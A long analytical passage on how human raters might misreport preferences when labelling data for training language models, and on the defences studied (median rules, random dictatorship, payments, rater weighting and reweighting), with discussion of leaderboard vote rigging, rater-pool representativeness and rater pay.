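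The gains can be small. If one of ten raters has a score gap of 1 between two answers but labels as if it were 3, they pick their favourite 95% of the time instead of 73%. If the trained model chooses each answer as often as the pool of raters does, it gives this rater's favourite 2.2 percentage points more often. Always picking the favourite would raise that gain to 2.7 points.

This counts as misreporting under Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition because an honest rater's labels have to reflect how strong their preferences are, including the hesitation that comes with weak ones, and the developer loses that information here. The term is still a little odd, since the rater more often chooses the answer they really prefer, which is also what a developer asks for by telling raters to concentrate.

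If every rater's honest labels always favour the answer they prefer, no rater can exaggerate a preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that honest labelling is then each rater's best choice. This seems to contradict the ten-rater example, where perfectly consistent raters gained by lying. The results differ because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two answers at the win rates the scores imply. Fitting the reward model matches the average win rates in the data, so under this assumption A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, whatever the six say about B and C. By lying, the six would only make the model choose C over B more often, which they don't want.

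Raters can gain by lying when training turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. With β at 5, the three lies raised A's share from 18% to 65%. With β at 1 and all three answers available, they would raise it only from 38% to 42%, while C's share would rise from 11% to 21%, leaving many of the six worse off. The developer's choice of β therefore affects how much raters can gain by lying.

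### Why no rule avoids this for free

A developer could look for a strategyproof rule, meaning one under which no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any such rule with k raters achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, or about a tenth with ten raters.

The proof uses the training method to decide an election. In any election where k voters rank a list of candidates, the voters can be treated as raters and the candidates as answers to a single request. Each answer has its own feature, so the method can score it independently. Each rater gets a benefit of 1 from their first choice, almost 1 from their second, and almost nothing from any other. The winner is whichever answer the trained model gives. If no rater can gain by misreporting to the training method, no voter can gain by misreporting in this election.

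Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins, is the only strategyproof voting rule when voters can hold any ranking, at least three candidates can win, and the rule involves no chance. So a strategyproof training method must either follow one rater or choose between at most two answers.

Both kinds of method do badly in some cases. Suppose a method follows rater 1, whose favourite answer is everyone else's last choice and whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. With ten raters, the method gives an answer worth 1 in total when another is worth almost 10. A method that can only give two answers fails when all ten raters think both are nearly worthless.

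Adding chance to the rule doesn't help much. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule using chance can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and about 0 to the others, and they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Following a randomly chosen rater gives an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth almost 10. A rule limited to two fixed candidates can't reliably select that second choice when it could be any of many answers.

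The theorem is correct, but several of its premises are demanding.

Strategyproofness requires honesty to be each rater's best choice whatever the others do, so a method fails if, in even one situation, a rater who knew everyone else's labels could gain by misreporting. Paid raters normally see only their own comparisons and don't know who else is rating, what β is, or how the developer will combine the labels. A developer might settle for a weaker standard that the theorem doesn't rule out, under which honesty is best on average, given what a rater could reasonably guess about the others.

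The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that raters might rank the answers in any order. If their preferences are single-peaked along a scale such as warm to blunt, the theorem doesn't apply, and rules based on the median rater can keep raters from gaining by misreporting.

The third premise is that each rater cares about the trained model's behaviour and can change it. Someone who contributes a few hundred labels to a dataset of a million has little influence and may never use the product. The bound is harshest for large pools, where raters usually have the least to gain by lying. With 10,000 raters, a perfectly strategyproof method could achieve only a ten-thousandth of the best welfare in the worst case, while most of the lies it prevents would gain the raters very little. I expect most developers with a pool that large would tolerate a small incentive to lie, and they would be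 right to.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which neither a company nor the public can gain by misreporting its preferences. The company filters a model's outputs and retrains the model on what remains. The public then keeps some of the new outputs by sharing and upvoting them, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the long run, only the company's favourite outputs survive, and among those, only the ones the public likes best.

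This fits the impossibility result, because the company is close to a dictator. The public has no reason to lie, since lying can't get it anything outside the company's favourites. The theorem treats the public as a single person, so it doesn't cover whether individual users could gain by misleading one another about what they like.

### Do real raters do this?

There is very little evidence that people who label training data misreport to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might do so to promote narratives they favour, but they don't report a case.

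Paid raters have a more immediate reason to misreport when the company checks them against an answer key. They want to keep their income, even if they don't care about the model.

The best evidence of an incentive to manipulate ratings comes from public leaderboards. On Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the models' ranks. A higher rank has value for developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses Arena, and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

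Min, Pang and colleagues showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that organised voters could raise or lower a chosen model's rank. According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, they worked with 1.7 million past votes, and in their simulations a few hundred extra votes were sometimes enough. Castle also cites a second study, in which about a thousand votes could manipulate a simulated leaderboard without proper protection. Those researchers then worked with Arena on its defences. Castle acknowledges that neither study shows what manipulating Arena would cost today. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in the threat, but this caveat weakens its own case.

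People with no connection to an AI company can also profit from a change in the ranking. The betting site Polymarket lets people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, and will settle the bets using Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. An anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated Arena's votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on the result. Arena's operators disputed that the manipulation worked.

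Vote manipulation is common elsewhere online. Castle reports that in July 2026 Reddit said it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. But the theorems don't quite describe those votes or a gambler's votes on Arena. The gambler wants to win a bet and may not care how any model behaves. In addition, leaderboard votes rank finished models, so they change a model's behaviour only if developers train on them or adjust their models to climb the ranking.

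Most developers couldn't detect strategic labels if they had them, so the lack of evidence from training data is only weak reassurance. In pooled data, the three lies about B and C look like three honest opinions. A developer who recorded who gave each label could notice that three people preferred the warm answer to the blunt one and the blunt one to the mixed one, which is strange if everyone simply has a favourite level of warmth. That pattern would justify asking them why, but it wouldn't prove they lied, since some people may honestly dislike the mixture.

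Strategic labelling seems most likely where a few people have real power over something they care about. If a company let a panel of ten decide how its model discusses abortion, each member would supply a tenth of the labels, and members who had talked to each other could probably guess how the others would vote. A company that gives raters this kind of authority has more reason to worry about misreporting than one that hires thousands of contractors to compare answers about presentations.

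## Rules that limit misreporting, and their cost

A company that gives a small panel real power over its model has good reason to want honest labels, even if getting them has drawbacks. The impossibility result rules out a strategyproof method that always keeps welfare high, but it assumes that raters can hold any preferences and that the method uses no payments. The defences in this section drop one of those assumptions or judge raters against an outside standard.

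### Following the median rater

Suppose five raters put weights of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2 on warmth, where a negative weight means the rater wants less of it. The mean is −0.6, so a developer who follows the mean makes the model less warm. If the rater whose weight is 2 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 1 and the model becomes warmer. The median, the middle of the five numbers, is −1 in both cases. That rater can move the median only by reporting a number below −1, which moves it further from the 2 they want.

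Kleine Buening and colleagues use this property in a training method called the pessimistic median:

1. The developer fits separate weights to each rater's comparisons, one for each feature of an answer, such as warmth or detail.
2. Around each fit, the developer marks out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that the rater's labels leave plausible. More labels make the set smaller.
3. The developer picks one plausible set of weights per rater and takes the median for warmth, then for detail, and so on. Doing this for every combination gives a set of plausible medians.
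4. The developer scores each possible model by whichever plausible median makes it look worst, and chooses the model with the highest worst-case score.

The last step stops the developer from acting on preferences it has barely measured. If the plausible medians for warmth range from −0.2 to 0.6, making the model either warmer or colder could be a mistake, so the developer leaves warmth at a neutral level.

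If raters could give the developer their exact weights, nobody could gain by lying. But the developer has to estimate the weights from labels, and an estimation error can turn a slightly positive median weight into a negative one, which sometimes makes a lie worthwhile. The upper limit on the gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour the model could end up with, including bad behaviour, because a liar could push the model in any direction.

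These guarantees assume that the developer can set each feature independently, for example by combining any level of warmth with any level of detail. Each feature is then decided by a separate vote, in which only the sign of the median matters.

The qualities of a real answer can't be freely adjusted one at a time, and the median no longer protects against misreporting when the developer has to choose from a short list of answers. Suppose the only choices are the two answers from the last section, the balanced one (warmth 1/2, detail 1/2) and the warm one (warmth 3/4, detail 0). Three raters have weights on warmth and detail of (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.4). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the balanced answer wins by 0.45 to 0.375. If the first rater claims a weight of 2 on warmth, the median for warmth rises to 1 and the warm answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The lie raises that rater's benefit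 from 0.25 to 0.375.

The median also does not reflect how strongly people care. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, with enough raters and labels, the method approaches the model with the highest welfare. Their proof relies on the median and the mean converging as the number of raters grows, which happens when preferences are symmetric but not in general. In the case where six of ten raters gain 1 from the warm answer and four lose 3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6. With ten thousand raters in the same proportions, both numbers would be the same, so the method would still choose the answer with the lower welfare.

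Even with symmetric preferences, the method may need very many labels. One part of the upper limit on lost welfare grows in proportion to the number of raters but shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels each rater gives. If the number of raters doubles, the developer needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep that part from growing. This is a worst-case limit, so the real requirement could be much lower. The support for the method comes from proofs rather than trials with people.

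Honest dissenters do reasonably well under a median. It counts their views as much as anyone else's on each feature and doesn't exclude them for being unusual, but they can't gain extra influence by caring more.

### Voting on one question at a time

Some models mostly choose between two given options, such as removing a post or leaving it up. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for these models, a developer can make honesty each rater's best choice by holding a separate vote on each question. An extra vote for an option must never make that option less likely to be chosen, and a unanimous vote must always decide the question. The developer could use a simple majority for some questions and require two-thirds for others.

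A vote on one question affects only that question, and can only help the option the rater votes for. A rater's total benefit is the sum of their benefits on all the questions, so they do best by voting honestly on every one. Raters also can't exaggerate, because the developer counts only which side they are on.

Nobody can vote on every question a model will face, so the researchers estimate each person's feature weights from a limited number of choices and use them to predict that person's votes on the rest. The theorem assumes these estimates are correct.

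One rule of this kind is random dictatorship. For each question, the developer draws one rater at random and follows that rater's preference. Raters can't gain by lying, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then it decides the outcome. Despite the name, no rater decides more than an occasional question, and if every rater is equally likely to be drawn, each option's chance of winning equals the share of raters who prefer it. The developer must set each rater's chance of being drawn before seeing the labels, since raters could otherwise try to improve their chances by changing their labels.

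Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that makes random choices can give every person the same average benefit as the lottery would, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to hold the lottery.

### Why RLHF resembles a random rater

Ordinary RLHF already does something similar. If the model later faces the same mix of two-option questions that raters saw, training on pooled labels gives everyone the same average benefit as copying a randomly drawn rater's label on each question. When raters always choose the option they prefer and each supplies the same share of labels on every question, this amounts to random dictatorship, so they can't benefit from lying.

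The resemblance holds on average but not for individual questions. Suppose the model compares each pair of the ten raters' three answers equally often and chooses between them at the win rates the fitted scores imply.

| Question | Fitted model gives the first answer | A random rater picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 42% | 60% |
| A or C | 78% | 60% |
| B or C | 82% | 100% |

The two columns differ on every question, but over all three, both procedures give A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%, so each person's average benefit is the same.

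The three raters who put A first by lying could gain only because the model chose among all three answers and training magnified small differences in score. The honesty result therefore applies well to a model that moderates a forum or ranks two patients, but it gives little reason to expect honest ratings for a chatbot that writes open-ended replies.

### What random dictatorship costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices in four settings to estimate how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship compared with the best achievable result. They again measured welfare relative to random choice. The last column shows how often a person's estimated weights predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation.

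| Choice | Average split | Welfare lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 83–17 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Which language-model answer is better | 80–20 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Which charity gets surplus food | 76–24 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Whom a runaway vehicle should spare | About 70–30 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The second row covers the 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset, while the food data come from only 19 people. The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided, because random dictatorship chooses the less popular option more often. On an 80–20 question where everyone cares equally, random dictatorship would lose 40% of the possible improvement. The losses in the table are smaller than this reasoning suggests, probably partly because one-sided questions contribute most of the welfare.

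In theory, there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do. It does worst when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. Even the ten raters come close to this when the four who dislike A lose 3 each. Random dictatorship then chooses A 60% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.84, compared with 0.90 for a coin flip.

None of the four datasets showed such an extreme pattern. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things, though not equally strongly. But some of the 2,387 people who rated language-model answers did worse under random dictatorship than they would have with random choices. A developer who wants to prevent that needs something like the floors on individual losses discussed earlier.

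The estimates for the runaway vehicle are less reliable than the others. The estimated weights predicted people's choices only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the 41.8% is a rough figure at best. The researchers also applied the rules to choices people had already made, so their results show how much would be lost under random dictatorship, but not whether people would answer more honestly under it.

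Random dictatorship gives honest dissenters more influence than a majority vote does, since a view held by 5% of raters decides about 5% of the questions. Raters who want the model to insult people also gain influence this way, so a developer would probably want to settle some questions before drawing raters at random.

### Charging for influence

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to charge people for the influence they gain by it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that describes what it wants. The developer then trains the model to maximize the total reported benefit minus a drift penalty.

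Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it likes some answers more than others but values them all at least a little, it can understate the value of the answer it likes least. The model will then give that answer less often, whatever the other groups report.

The researchers adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard tool from auction theory. Each group pays the amount by which its presence reduces the benefit to everyone else. Suppose six raters form a group that values A at 1 each, and the other four form a group that values B at 3 each. Leaving out the drift penalty, B wins by 12 to 6. Without the four, A would have won and the six would have gained 6, so the four pay 6 and are still ahead by 6. If the six claim that A is worth 3 to each of them, A wins by 18 to 12. They gain 6 but pay 12, the amount the four lose, so they would have done better by telling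 the truth.

The protection works only against participants who act alone. Suppose the developer charges the six as individuals, and they agree beforehand to lie and claim 3 each. If any one of them were left out, A would still win by 15 to 12. No individual has changed the outcome, so A wins and none of them pays.

Calculating the payments exactly takes a lot of computation because, for each group, the developer must train another model that leaves that group out to see what the others would have received. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can reuse versions of the model saved during training, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stop the extra training runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can leave the developer owing a group money. Under fairly mild conditions, any payment rule that makes honesty the best choice and never pays money out must charge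 at least as much as this one.

The experiments with these payments used Llama-2 7B, an older open-weight model, with reward models standing in for the groups and no human participants. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or the strength of its preferences got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the benefit, so honest reporting was best in every case tested.

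A group pays only if it changes the result, however unusual its views. It then has to pay even if it was honest, as the four raters do above. Measuring preferences in money also favours groups that have more of it. Hospitals buying a shared service might accept this arrangement, but it makes little sense for hired raters, who expect the company to pay them and may never use the model.

Advertising is probably the most natural use. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. For example, if a user asks how to learn an instrument online, sellers of music lessons and of instruments might both bid for a mention. The standard payment rule guarantees honesty only if the platform finds the best possible reply, which is impractical with so many possible replies.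 The auction instead draws a limited number of candidate replies and picks one at random, favoring those that advertisers value and that the ordinary chatbot would be likely to write. A different payment formula makes honesty each advertiser's best choice on average, even with few candidates.

Soumalias and colleagues note that the same design could combine other people's preferences wherever charging them is reasonable. Charging wouldn't be reasonable for a panel that a company had promised a say in how its model discusses abortion, because members could buy extra influence.

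Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so the developer doesn't need an answer key. The simplest version pays a bonus for agreeing with a randomly chosen rater, which penalizes honest raters in the minority. If 70% of raters prefer the warm answer and 30% prefer the blunt one, someone who prefers the blunt answer earns the bonus about 30% of the time by being honest and about 70% of the time by pretending to prefer the warm one. More careful versions adjust for how common each answer is. But bonuses work only on raters who care more about the money than about how the model behaves, so they suit careless contractors better than people trying to steer the model.

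### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward raters with influence instead of money. Training runs in rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, raters state the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer averages their numbers using a weight for each rater. It then releases the model, learns which answers customers preferred, and updates the weights:

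new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the rater's stated probability and the customers' verdict, which is recorded as 1 or 0. The parameter α controls how quickly weights fall.

Squared error rewards honest forecasts. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the warm answer has an expected error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). If they claim to be certain, their expected error rises to 0.30. Exaggerating therefore reduces their influence later. Hao and Duan also prove that over many rounds, the weighted average does nearly as well as always following the most accurate rater, which a plain average doesn't achieve.

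This works well if the developer wants to predict what customers like, but it sharply reduces the influence of raters whose own tastes differ. Suppose customers prefer warm answers 70% of the time, and one rater who likes bluntness honestly gives the warm answer a 0 in every comparison. Their average squared error is 0.7, compared with 0.21 for a rater who always gives it 0.7. With five raters, 100 rounds and the recommended α of about 0.12, the blunt rater ends up with about one five-hundredth of the other's weight. They could keep their influence by forecasting customers' taste, but then the data would no longer include their own preference. In Coyne's terms, the method suits raters who provide evidence about a community but defeats the purpose of giving raters authority.

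Hao and Duan also assume that raters want a large weight for its own sake. A median then no longer encourages honesty. The rater whose number is the median sets the result, so everyone tries to be that rater, and all the reports can settle on the same number, whatever people really think. Kleine Buening and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about medians because they assume that raters care about how the model behaves. A developer therefore can't choose between these defences without some idea of what its raters want. Hao and Duan's simulations don't show this, because they generated both the raters' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random.

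### Filtering users' ratings

Companies that train on users' clicks have a more basic problem, because many users may click without reading. A company can't easily mix in questions with known answers, since users write their own requests, and it can't make them answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than chance. Their model of users is

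P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often fully attentive users pick that answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and someone clicking at random 50%. The company estimates η from each user's record and drops the users with the lowest values.

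Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. Dropping the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter can't work if the two models are equally good, because attentive and careless users then look the same.

In these simulations, all attentive users had the same taste, but real users' tastes differ. A user who reads carefully but likes the weaker model's short, blunt answers might choose the stronger model in only 25 of 50 comparisons. The formula would rate that user's attentiveness at about zero, the same as a random clicker's, and the company would throw their ratings away. Cai and Li suggest that companies could group users or account for the content of requests when users differ in how often they prefer the stronger model. A company could also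 check whether a low-scoring user's choices follow a pattern that random clicking wouldn't produce, such as always favouring the shorter answer.

The filter offers little protection against strategic users. Someone who wants to change how a model discusses abortion could choose the better answer on every other subject, earn a high attentiveness score, and lie only when abortion comes up. Cai and Li also propose rewarding attentive users with points or badges. If users worked out how the company awarded these, those with unusual tastes would have a reason to hide their preferences, as paid raters do when they know the company is checking their answers against a key.

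## Who gets to rate, and how much each person counts

Filters and attention checks affect only people who have already started rating. Most people who use a model or are affected by it never rate anything, and those who do can differ greatly in how much they influence the model.

People's influence on the reward model is unequal for four reasons. Some people can't take part, because the task is only in English, the platform doesn't recruit in their country or the pay isn't worth their time. Developers screen out others after they start. Among those who remain, a few may give thousands of labels while most give a handful. Finally, whoever chooses the requests and candidate answers limits what raters can express a preference about. A developer can correct for unequal numbers of labels afterwards by weighting them, but this doesn't recover the views of people who never took part or show how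 raters would have answered questions they weren't asked.

### A share of the labels is a share of the vote

Reward-model training adds up the loss over all the comparisons, and each comparison counts once. Suppose several raters compare answers A and B. If s₁, s₂ and so on are their shares of the labels, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their chances of preferring A, then A's win rate in the pooled labels is

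s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

Training a reward model on pooled labels works like a weighted vote, where each rater's weight is their share of the labels. Someone who labels 500 pairs counts ten times as much as someone who labels 50, perhaps only because they had more free time or needed the money.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparisons Anthropic published from its 2022 project came from 115 raters. There are 169,352 comparisons, an average of about 1,470 per rater. The published data doesn't record who gave which label, so outsiders can't tell whether a few raters supplied most of them.

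Suppose a company trains its chatbot on users' clicks. Heavy users are 30% of users but give 80% of the labels, and they like the warm answer A more than other people do.

| | Share of users | Share of labels | Prefer A to B | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30% | 80% | 70% | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Everyone else | 70% | 20% | 30% | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 |

In the pooled labels, A wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Among all users, 42% prefer it (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). The reward model therefore scores A 0.49 above B, whereas labels in proportion to the population would have put A 0.32 below B. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, then after training with β at 5 it would give A 92% of the time, compared with 17% under proportional labels.

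However, 42% isn't obviously the right number. If heavy users also send 80% of the messages, always giving A would suit the user in 62% of conversations, so counting conversations favours A even though counting people favours B. A developer has to decide which to count before it can say that anyone is over-represented.

### What reweighting costs

If the developer decides to count people, it can multiply the loss on each comparison by the weight in the last column of the table. Heavy users' labels then make up 30% of the total weight and everyone else's make up 70%, and A's win rate is 42%.

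The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 200 labels (out of every 1,000) that came from everyone else. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390. The 1,000 labels are worth about as much as 390 labels collected in the right proportions. The margin of error on A's win rate is roughly 4.5 percentage points either way, instead of 2.8.

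A developer can limit this loss by capping the weights. A cap of 2 raises the effective sample size to about 537, but it also moves the estimate from 42% to 47%, partway back to the answer the developer was trying to correct. Collecting more labels from people who aren't heavy users works much better. Another 200 labels from them would raise the effective sample size from 390 to 748, while 200 more from heavy users would raise it to only 394.

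These figures treat every label as if it came from a different person. If the 1,000 labels came from 50 people who each gave 20, and each person's choices were all the same, the developer would have only 50 independent answers, 40 from heavy users and 10 from others. The margin of error would then be about 20 points. A big dataset can therefore contain very little information about a group.

### What reweighting can't repair

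Weighting raters' labels can't help a group that gave none, and it is nearly as ineffective for a group that gave very few. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined 600 conversations from a public dataset collected on Arena, the leaderboard site. English prompts made up 76.3% of the sample, though an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English. Chinese made up 1.8% of the sample, though 19.4% of internet users use it. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

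The single Arabic conversation would have to count 31 times to match Arabic speakers' share of internet users, so one person would represent all of them. Reweighting every language this way would make estimates from the 600 conversations only as precise as estimates from about 83 equally weighted ones.

The sample comes from 2023 data, so it doesn't measure today's votes on Arena. It also records the language of the prompt, and many people who write to a chatbot in English speak another language at home. Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena's ranking reflects what English-speaking early adopters prefer, but the language figures support "English-speaking" better than "early adopters".

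Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who rated resemble those who didn't. Suppose half of the people outside the heavy-user group would never click a rating button, and 50% of these non-raters prefer A, compared with 30% of those who do click. The true share preferring A among all users is then 49%, but the reweighted estimate is still 42%. The developer can't detect this error from its labels, because the non-raters don't provide any.

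Finally, a person who supplies no more labels than anyone else can still supply a large share of the labels on one subject. If a group makes up 30% of raters and raises abortion in 20% of its conversations, while everyone else raises it in 5%, the group supplies 63% of the labels about abortion. Weights based on each group's total number of labels would not change this. The developer would need separate weights for each subject, which would reduce the effective sample size again.

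### Recruiting a broader pool

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by recruiting more carefully. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They matched their US and UK samples to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample.

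Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held about six conversations each on subjects of their choice. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Everyone had the same quota of conversations, so no one person could dominate the data.

Zhang and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta, collected the much larger Community Alignment dataset. They hired 3,603 people in five countries through a data-labelling company. Of the comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 of the prompts, so a developer can see how raters split on the same question. In PRISM and Anthropic's data, each prompt normally has one rater.

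A third project, HUMAINE, ranks finished models rather than training one. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once and say which was better. They recruited these participants from 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, then adjusted the results to match census figures.

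| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 | 23,404 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US, UK |
| Average comparisons per rater | 18 | 65 | About 1 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90, by country and education | £9 |
| Who wrote the opening request | The rater | The researchers or the rater | The rater |
| People in the demographically balanced part | 473 | 2,215 | Whole sample adjusted to the census |

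Kirk and colleagues used their ratings to simulate what happens when different panels choose a model for everyone. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how highly the whole US sample, and groups within it, had rated that model. Panels of 10 picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men picked models that the US sample rated lower than those picked by mixed panels of the same size.

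Panels of 100 white people did better than representative panels for the US sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members, so a developer who looked only at average welfare would have had no reason to object to an all-white panel. No panel could please most people with a single model, because even the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it was one of four options.

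These pools are broader than a typical contractor group, but they still leave out many people. PRISM participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. HUMAINE covers two countries. Both include only Prolific users willing to work for about £9 an hour. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that carefully recruited participants matter, although the data is public, so others can check the analysis.

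### Who gets screened out

Attention checks can undo some of this work. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts. Two items contained an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. The researchers excluded 46.8% of participants for failing those items, answering too few questions or answering too fast, a rate they describe as in line with earlier studies. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to warn people who made little effort, gave them a chance to improve, and removed less than 1.6%.

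High exclusion rates skew the pool if some groups fail checks more often than others. Suppose a pool consists of two equal groups, and a check removes 60% of one and 34% of the other. It removes 47% of the pool, and the first group's share falls from 50% to 38%. The people removed from that group may have been careless, or they may have been reading in a second language or on a phone. A developer who knows the group of each person removed can at least measure the effect and recruit replacements.

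Juzek and Ward tested whether raters cause chatbots to overuse words such as "nuanced". The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Training with β at 5 would turn this very slight preference into 62%. The researchers point out that users may not share their raters' taste in words, but their experiment can't show whether users do, because it had no comparison group from other regions.

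### Who chooses the questions and the answers

Raters who write their own requests partly control what the model learns about. In PRISM, US participants raised abortion more often than participants from any other region, and older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. So the people who raise a subject most have the most votes on how the model handles it. But the differences between groups were limited. Kirk and colleagues found that in 84% of clusters of very similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as varied as a random draw would produce. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked roughly whether God exists.

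One contributor can also shape a dataset that nobody thinks of as a vote. Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. They traced these questions to one person, whose questions therefore carry 2.7% of the weight in every model's score.

The candidate answers restrict raters even more than the requests do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model only writes secular replies, raters who want a religious one have to choose among secular ones, and their labels won't record that preference.

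The researchers tested how common this is by having YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, using samples matched to each country's population. Respondents chose among four replies to everyday requests. Three were hand-picked to differ in values, such as traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. By the researchers' measure, those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four answers sampled from the same model usually included no traditional ones.

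Adding more raters, or balancing them better, wouldn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. They then simulated raters who consistently favoured particular values and trained models on their choices. Training barely changed the models' values when the candidate replies were ordinary, but with the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions around 70–90% of the time.

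The experiment shows that varied answers make such preferences learnable, but it doesn't measure how satisfied real people would be, because an AI judge both simulated the raters and scored the results. Someone also has to decide what counts as variety. A prompt about diverse values may produce religious and secular replies but no blunt ones.

### What paid raters are free to say

Study participants can usually say what they like, but contractors who rate for AI companies work under stricter conditions. Juzek and Ward note that companies often recruit these contractors in the Global South. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Developers disclose so little about their procedures that outsiders can't tell what share of the labels comes from each group.

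Pay for AI training work varies widely. AITraining.jobs is a commercial site that collects listings from dozens of platforms. On 5 December 2026, the median rate advertised on its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page was $50 an hour, and only 18% of the jobs were open to people anywhere in the world. According to the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card*, for work open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

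Those are advertised rates, and many of the jobs are for specialists. A rater who scored real chats against a rubric for the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects averaged $17–20 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British rater who earned $15 an hour but did 12 hours of unpaid training for every 36 hours of paid work, which works out to $11.25 an hour. The lowest figure comes from AFP, which reported that Remotasks, which has the same owner as Outlier, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours (reposted in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*).

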